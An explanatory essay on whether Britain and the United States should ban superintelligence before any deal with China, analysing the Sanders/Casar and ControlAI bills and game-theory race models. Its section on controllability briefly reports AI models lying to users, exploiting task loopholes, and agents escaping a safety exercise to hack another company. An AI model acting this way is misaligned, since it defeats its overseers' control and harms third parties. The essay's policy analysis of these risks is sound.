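# Should Western countries prohibit the most dangerous AI at home before any agreement with China?

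## What a domestic prohibition means and why China is the standing objection

A domestic prohibition on superintelligence is a national law that bans its development inside one country's borders, whatever other countries allow. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, but several of the largest AI companies aim to build one, and in 2026 legislators in Washington and London put forward bills to ban it. Most supporters of a ban fear that humans could not control such a system. The most common objection is that China would continue developing it anyway.

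### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in small ways that would matter in a statute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the best-known open letters on the subject, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but negotiated badly might meet the second definition but not the first. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont behind the American bill, adds autonomy,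 describing a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

"Superintelligence" has also acquired a much looser official use. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). So when American officials describe a dialogue with China on superintelligence, they mean AI in general, while the proposed bans concern something narrower.

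Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are far easier to find and count than ideas, so many proposals regulate compute. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times their limit.

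Such a limit applies to precursors, meaning the computing power, data centres, techniques and existing models from which someone might one day build superintelligence. A ban is awkward because most precursors are useful in themselves. A cluster of chips that could train a dangerous system can also run chatbots for office workers. Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, as Scher and colleagues concede, and better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute, so a fixed threshold allows more capable systems over time. Supporters believe that waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. But a country that restricts precursors gives up something valuable straight away, and the objection about China is largely about doing so alone.

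### Why some researchers think superintelligence could not be controlled

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop. The argument for expecting it starts with how companies train these systems. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, rather than engineers writing that behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell with certainty from the finished weights why the model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues infer that nobody can directly give a model a chosen goal either.

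They then point to failures in existing models. Users can still get models to produce output that developers tried to block, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users. Later, in the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios. The worry is that such faults will persist in systems too capable for anyone to correct afterwards. Those systems could also arrive quickly. If AI takes over AI research, each generation might help build the next, and the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite put the median date for that automation between 2028 and 2033.

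This does not prove that control is impossible, and its proponents present it as a set of intuitions that they consider strong enough to justify the policy. Researchers disagree about how much weight it deserves. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues quote, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Some of the people building the technology hold similar views, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

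Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has indicated that he joined the race because he thought the race would happen without him. The objection about China is the same reasoning applied to countries.

### Who builds frontier models, and where

Most frontier developers are American. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and xAI also build large models in the United States. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. Britain therefore has direct legal authority over one of the leading laboratories, but that authority is weaker than it looks because Alphabet could try to move a prohibited project to California.

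The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou; Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance in Beijing; and MiniMax in Shanghai. Several publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They are short of computing power, partly because American export controls limit which chips Nvidia may sell them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build up a domestic supply.

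### One law, two training runs

Suppose Congress bans training runs above some threshold. The law would stop a laboratory in San Francisco from going ahead with one, because the company is subject to American courts, inspectors can enter the buildings that house its chips, and its executives would risk prosecution. It would not apply to DeepSeek training a model of the same size in Hangzhou. Export controls may make the Chinese run slower and more expensive, but those controls existed before the ban. When the run finishes, the most capable model in the world may be Chinese, and American companies would be barred from training one to match it.

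Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This estimate measures the distance to the American frontier at that time. It does not forecast when a Chinese superintelligence would appear, because, as they acknowledge, it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from that frontier to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want AI development halted, and they conclude from the estimate that a halt must extend to all countries. If only the United States and China agreed to halt, without enforcement elsewhere, they expect the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

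In the example, the law did stop the run in California, which is a gain for anyone who thinks that run was the dangerous one. The gloomy ending depends on DeepSeek advancing just as fast without new American models to learn from, and on Beijing changing nothing in response to the American ban. Supporters of a domestic prohibition dispute both points. The example is harsher for Britain, because a law that stopped Google DeepMind in London would not stop companies in California or Hangzhou.

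### Four policies that people confuse

People use "ban" and "pause" for quite different policies, and an objection that tells against one may miss another.

A domestic prohibition like the one in the example binds one country's laboratories whatever other countries do. The British and American bills are of this kind, though Sanders also wants his legislation to direct the federal government to work with other countries against superintelligence everywhere.

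Others would accept only a conditional limit, a ban that takes effect when named rivals accept it too. Until then, American companies could keep building. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what such an agreement might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, intelligence agencies would help locate existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. No one could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which was worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would cede the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Because the treaty would bind China, the objection that China would race ahead is weak. The doubts are whether Beijing would sign and whether inspectors would catch cheating.

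Pacing, the idea behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Companies or countries can pace together or alone. A country that paces alone gives up part of its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of its rival's. If the American lead really is six months, a three-month delay would halve it and leave the United States in front. The case for pacing alone then depends on how long the lead is and whether three months of extra safety work would achieve much.

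Under unrestricted competition, a country puts no limit on AI development at home and relies on staying ahead for safety. The Trump administration's public statements come closest to this position. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Bessent has argued the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. He said attackers were already using the Chinese models. The administration does impose limits on China, by restricting chip sales.

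### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The public campaign for a halt began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable and "include all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It does not mention China or address whether one government should act without the others. It has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

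The same institute's next large appeal, a one-sentence statement released on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition with no fixed end date. It would bar the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as signatories. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety covered it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute later listed about 134,000.

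Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures, according to Hardin. Both readings fit the text. The drafters also did not specify who should enact the prohibition or whether a country should go first, so someone who wants a treaty with China and someone who wants an act of Congress next month could both sign.

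The institute published a poll of Americans alongside it. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since a person can want more regulation and still want to beat China.

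In 2026 the demand for a prohibition reached legislatures while the American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in May, and by July they planned to hold the first American-Chinese dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 3 September Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. In mid-September more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). On 23 September American lawmakers unveiled the Sanders bill, which includes a new federal department for AI, according to Barrett's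 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Three days later Washington and Beijing announced a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

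The dialogue between the governments covers testing advanced models before release and alerts about serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a brief summary of a CNBC report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between Washington and Beijing limits what either country's laboratories may build, so a prohibition passed now would be unilateral.

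## The British and American bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills, one American and one British, would enact the prohibition the campaign demands. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, are behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Labour MP Alex Sobel is behind the British bill, which a campaign group drafted. A third bill, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres and cut off chip exports to countries without similar rules. None of the three is law, and all would bind companies at home without requiring China to act first.

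### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause that covers different systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill on 3 September, gives two tests for superintelligence, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

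By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, the first test was narrower. A system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, rather than match it, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The change matters because AI that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some people think it has arrived. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model named Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. Under the earlier wording, the ban might have applied to a model that had just gone on the market.

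The bill would also prohibit systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

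The pause covers "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below it, so an American company could train a model of that size during the pause as long as the model showed none of the six characteristics. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An administration that was slow to fill the department's posts would therefore prolong the pause, even if it wanted American companies to build faster. After the pause, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

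Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

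Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), mentions China. Both describe a clause making it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls". The new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. But the conditions for ending the pause are all American and the ban is permanent, so both would stay in force even if China refused every treaty.

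Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports his reply that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". His reply is an argument against self-regulation and doesn't address the objection about China. Sanders has addressed China separately, by urging Trump to work with Xi on limits that include a ban on superintelligence.

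The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity. The report also described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, opposes the bill and called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

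Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it does not pass by early January 2027. Other members prefer regulation to a ban. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce only voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents, as Common Dreams reported in September. The stronger proposals made by early December 2026 would have a regulator evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but would not ban superintelligence as such.

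### Does the American bill ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise the models that frontier laboratories build today. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics, any one of which is enough to make a system illegal.

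The phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves some room for argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling is "great", but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill also counts as a precursor anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an engineer could be prosecuted without meaning to build anything prohibited.

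Casar had already answered a cruder version of the complaint in September, telling reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the bill would outlaw a program that reads X-rays, which has none of the listed characteristics. It does not address frontier models, and on those the sponsors seem closer to agreeing with Schlangen than to rebutting the charge. In the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar described existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The release also presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the commitments each made to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards.

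The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests a milder outcome, in which a company removes only the dangerous ability from a model. That might work for some hacking skills. But much of AI research is writing code, so it is hard to see how anyone could remove a model's ability to speed up that research and still leave it good at coding. Schlangen's reading of the list therefore looks largely right, and the remaining disagreement is over whether covering today's best models is a drafting error or the purpose of the bill.

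Casar may settle for a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might win Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, according to Schlangen, uses the term once and never defines it.

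### ControlAI's bill for Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and has published the full text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI describes the bill as a first step toward an international agreement.

The British bill defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to the state, without comparing it to human intelligence. Under section 3, an artificial superintelligence system is one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This would allow an AI that outdid every mathematician but could not threaten the state, while banning a system with mediocre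 general abilities that could disable the police, although few researchers would call that system superintelligent. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an account of the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that Sobel explained the definition to the Commons by comparing such a system to a rogue power stationed inside British data centres. The definition avoids the argument over what counts as matching a human, but it is just as hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army.

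The draft therefore relies heavily on precursors, and it treats three kinds differently:

- Resources, which must include compute. The government would monitor these without capping them. Designated providers would keep a register of who uses their chips, how much and for what purpose, and every provider would have to report suspected offences.
- Skills, meaning the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop weapons and other dangerous technology. A system has such a skill only if it can use it "independently", with no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour in training.
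- Accelerants, which must include automated AI research. This covers work aimed at AI systems that do much of the research themselves and choose its objectives or methods without a person approving each main stage. The draft would make such work a crime.

The British definition is more precise than the American list on the point Schlangen attacked. Under it, a programmer who uses an AI assistant to write code and approves each stage is not automating research, but a laboratory whose stated goal is an AI system that runs its own research programme would be committing an offence from the day it started work.

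Under the skills provisions, a developer that failed to take the precautions would face a fine. But section 7 also counts any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If an improvement happened by accident, the law would presume that the developer ran a substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk or carried on unreasonably. Good intentions, a research purpose or compliance with a voluntary safety code would be no defence. A company that trains a model to find security flaws autonomously would find much of its ordinary work legally risky, even if it sells the service to defenders.

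A convicted company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights, training data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. The home secretary could suspend activities, and could give a company emergency directions even if it had broken no rule. These directions would last up to six months and could be renewed.

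The draft does not mention China. The only foreign governments it names are Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Section 32 would oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and with measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". Those measures are the closest the draft comes to a policy for a country that refuses. The home secretary would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and publish negotiating objectives in the first annual report. A minister who did this without securing any agreement would still have complied. The domestic offences would take effect three months after royal assent, whatever happened in the talks. Another section requires plans in case someone builds superintelligence outside the United Kingdom, so the drafters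 did consider that a British ban might not prevent it.

According to Stan, Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets backbenchers propose legislation in a brief speech, and its second reading was set for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of the introduction that such bills very rarely become law without government support, and that ministers had refused to give it, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel conceded that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but expected it to force the government to confront the threat.

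### The data-centre moratorium and its export clause

The March bill would directly restrict a precursor to superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, which it defines to include sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have very dense or liquid-cooled racks. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented it as a way to allow time for federal rules. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

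The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of demands and had expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and prevent job losses. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and require them to provide union jobs and get the consent of local communities.

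Section 4 would require the commerce secretary, from the day the act took effect, to prohibit the export of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to these domestic demands. The prohibition would also cover re-exports through third countries and transfers inside the country concerned, so a government that wanted this American hardware would have to pass similar laws first.

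This bill is the only one of the three with a specific penalty for countries that do not adopt similar laws, and it would apply to China without naming it. But it would hurt America's allies more. The list goes far beyond safety, and probably no country's laws would satisfy it on the first day, so on a strict reading Britain and Japan would lose access to American AI chips along with China. Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips still open to them, so they have less to lose. Much would depend on how the commerce secretary interpreted "comparable", which the bill does not define. A lenient reading would spare the allies, but any country with a few AI laws could then qualify too.

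The moratorium Sanders proposed does not depend on China or any other country doing the same. Oddly, the bill's findings cite in its support two industry leaders whose positions were conditional. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

### What a national ban would reach

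Google DeepMind could not avoid the British bill's prohibition just by moving a training run to a data centre in Iowa. Section 38 covers any activity if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom, so researchers in London who designed the model and ran the training remotely would still risk prosecution. So would Alphabet's executives in California if they directed or materially influenced work in London. The fine depends on the convicted company's turnover, so prosecutors would have good reason to prosecute Alphabet as well as its London subsidiary.

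If Alphabet moved the whole project to California, including the researchers and the decisions, British law would not apply to it. The draft states that nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the United Kingdom. The same rule would exempt a British company's overseas subsidiary, provided that it was not run from Britain. Britain would lose Alphabet's laboratory without preventing the system from existing. This is leakage, in which activity that one country restricts moves to another or grows there. Alphabet could move more easily than a start-up because it is large and already has most of its AI staff and computing power outside Britain.

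Leaving the United States would be harder, because so much of the industry's staff, money and computing power is there. The sponsors' summary of the September bill does not cover companies that relocate. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a subsidiary in Singapore might escape the ban on development. Its parent in San Francisco might still break the law by paying for the work, since the bill also prohibits funding a system with a precursor characteristic. The March bill restricts relocation more directly. An American company that built its data centre in Norway to avoid the moratorium could not ship American chips there unless Norway had comparable laws, although chips already installed abroad could keep running.

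Existing models raise a different problem. The American ban on possession would, on its face, apply to any model with a listed characteristic, whenever and wherever it was trained. It would therefore cover Chinese open-weight models on American computers. An American firm running one that could automate AI research would be breaking the law while DeepSeek or Alibaba went on developing the next version. The British draft does not make possession an offence. Its precursor rules mostly cover improving a model, so a company could keep running an existing one with strong hacking skills unless the home secretary issued an emergency direction, but it would risk prosecution if it trained the model further. A British court could order a convicted company to destroy a model and every copy of it, but once the weights were public, the court could not reach copies in other countries.

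## The case for prohibiting at home whatever China does

Few people who want to slow AI down defend an American halt while China continues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue from March 2026, the supporter of a pause wants a bilateral agreement, but the opponent will discuss only a unilateral one. A smaller group would have a country prohibit superintelligence without waiting for its rival, though its members disagree about why and about how much to prohibit. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that each power would refrain from building superintelligence out of self-interest. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, believes that each has a duty to stop, and that an American pause would also slow the countries that copy American research. ControlAI thinks any country is right to ban superintelligence unilaterally,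 but opposes giving up data centres or existing AI unilaterally.

### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued against a strategy that Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and then use military superiority and the offer of a share in the benefits to win over other countries. Tegmark replied that this would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. In an ordinary arms race, he wrote, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He called this one a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either reached AGI, or human-level AI, which he expected companies to build before anyone knew how to control it.

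If that is right, neither country needs a treaty to have a reason to stop. In the discussion beneath the essay, Tegmark called it "flawed to think that China or the US would only abstain from AGI" because of an agreement between them. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a domestic company build something that would disempower it. Once both had prevented uncontrollable AGI at home, they would share an interest in making other countries prevent it too. Tegmark therefore expects domestic bans to come first and cooperation afterwards, the reverse of the order most treaty proposals assume.

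He proposes a domestic system like the licensing of medicines. Governments would set safety standards, and companies would have to show that their products met them. Companies could develop "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, at full speed. AGI would have to wait, like an unapproved drug, until someone could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. He points out that regulators already demand such figures for jet engines, whose failure rate must stay below 0.0001% per hour. Countries adopted those standards for their own benefit and discussed them with foreign regulators later. He also thinks people would lose little by waiting, because controllable tools could deliver nearly everything they want from AI.

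Tegmark says neither government has acted on this interest because a well-funded disinformation campaign, like those for tobacco and leaded gasoline, has persuaded leaders that companies will learn to control AGI in time. So his argument predicts only what governments would do if they shared his estimate of the danger. Two years after the essay, the United States still has no such standards in law.

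Several readers objected to this argument. One wrote that leaders might accept some chance of an uncontrollable AGI if the alternative was a takeover by the other side, and that a country could regulate consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military. This reader thought the argument works only if each side can trust the other to apply its standards everywhere, which takes cooperation, or if everyone knows that AGI would very probably escape control. Another reader thought fear might work against Tegmark's aim, because an official who believes a laboratory can safely contain AGI for study may want one more urgently after hearing how dangerous a rival's would be.

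Tegmark told people who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction that it would still be crazy for either the United States or China to build AGI without a convincing plan for preventing loss of control. He said both could keep improving controllable AI, and he presumed that nuclear deterrence would continue to discourage both from attempting conquest. When another reader asked what the United States should do if compelling evidence emerged that China wanted AGI as quickly as possible, Tegmark repeated that each country would abstain out of self-interest. His answer doesn't address what to do if China misjudges its interest or judges it differently.

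### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that gap. Suppose the American government scores the possible outcomes like this:

- Nobody builds superintelligence: 0.
- Anyone builds it and loses control: −100, for every country.
- The United States builds it and keeps control: +10.
- China builds it and keeps control: −30.

Suppose that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, and that each country finishes first half the time if both race. Suppose also that the chance of losing control, p, is the same whether or not the United States races. Losing control scores −100, a Chinese win with control scores −30, and an American win with control scores +10. Abstaining then scores −30 − 70p on average. Racing averages −10 if control holds, so it scores −10 − 90p. Racing therefore scores higher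 by 20(1 − p) for every p below 1.

This result counts against the simplest version of the self-interest argument. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% should still race against a rival who will build regardless, though the advantage over abstaining is narrow. On these assumptions, abstaining does nothing to prevent the catastrophe and gives up the even chance that a controlled superintelligence would be American.

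Abstaining is the better choice only if it has an effect such as lowering the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, or leading China to stop as well. The table shows how large either effect would have to be on its own to justify abstaining.

| Chance of losing control in a race | Score for racing | Score for abstaining at the same risk | Abstaining is better if it cuts the risk to below | Or if it gives China a chance of stopping above |
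|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −19 | −37 | no cut is enough | 49% |
| 25% | −32.5 | −47.5 | 4% | 32% |
| 50% | −55 | −65 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | −91 | −93 | 87% | 2% |

If abstaining cut the risk of losing control to 30%, it would be justified when racing carried a risk above about 46%. If racing carried a risk below about 22%, no cut would justify abstaining, because racing would score better than −30, the score for even a perfectly safe Chinese superintelligence. For people who think loss of control very likely, even a slight effect on China would therefore justify abstaining, while people who put the risk at 10% would need roughly even odds that China would stop.

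These payoff sizes are assumptions, and all of them can reasonably be disputed. In *Winning Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a country would do with AGI in the year or so before China had its own, and finds no obvious answer. If there is none, +10 is too high. But a smaller payoff would only narrow the gap between racing and abstaining. If China is certain to build and the risk is unchanged, racing comes out ahead under any plausible payoffs, as long as the United States prefers its own controlled superintelligence to China's, because racing gives it a chance of getting the first instead of the second. The case for prohibiting alone therefore depends on how Western restraint would change Chinese conduct.

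The example treats the first superintelligence as decisive, so a second project adds no danger. Dropping that assumption helps the advocates of prohibition. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) notes that abstaining becomes the better choice over a wide range of risks if the loser's AI can also escape and cause a catastrophe. If both projects in the example ran to completion, each with the same independent risk, abstaining would be better whenever that risk was above about 22%, even if this did not influence China, because an American project would add a second chance of disaster. The case is stronger still if American laboratories are the most likely to lose control.

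### What the formal models support

People who say the race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The example is a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk, p, is low. If China abstained, a lone American project would score 10 − 110p, which falls below zero once p passes about 9%. Above that level, the United States does best by not building if China doesn't build either.

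*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that the switch happens when the risk of catastrophe exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* and called the situation a trust dilemma. Root (2026) modeled the race for the think tank RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and likewise found that adding the accumulating risks of misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

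These results support half of Tegmark's argument. Above the threshold, neither country would gain by breaking a mutual halt, so an agreement would need verification more than punishment. But in a trust dilemma, a country still does better to race if its rival is racing. The models therefore give more support to a ban that both countries can verify than to one that a country keeps whatever its rival does.

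*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival races. In the paper's model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, pausing is the better choice if losing control would be more than about 9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. That threshold applies when the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take, and it falls to about 2 when they are less sure. The threshold is lower for the state in front than for the one behind. In some cases the leader should pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

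If catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, as in the worked example, an evenly matched United States does better in their model by pausing alone. The answers differ because a pausing state in their model can still win. It moves more slowly but with complete safety, and it finishes first about 18% of the time against an equally capable racer. A permanent prohibition removes that chance, which makes racing the better choice in the model however bad the catastrophe is. The model therefore supports extra care by a leader more strongly than it supports a ban.

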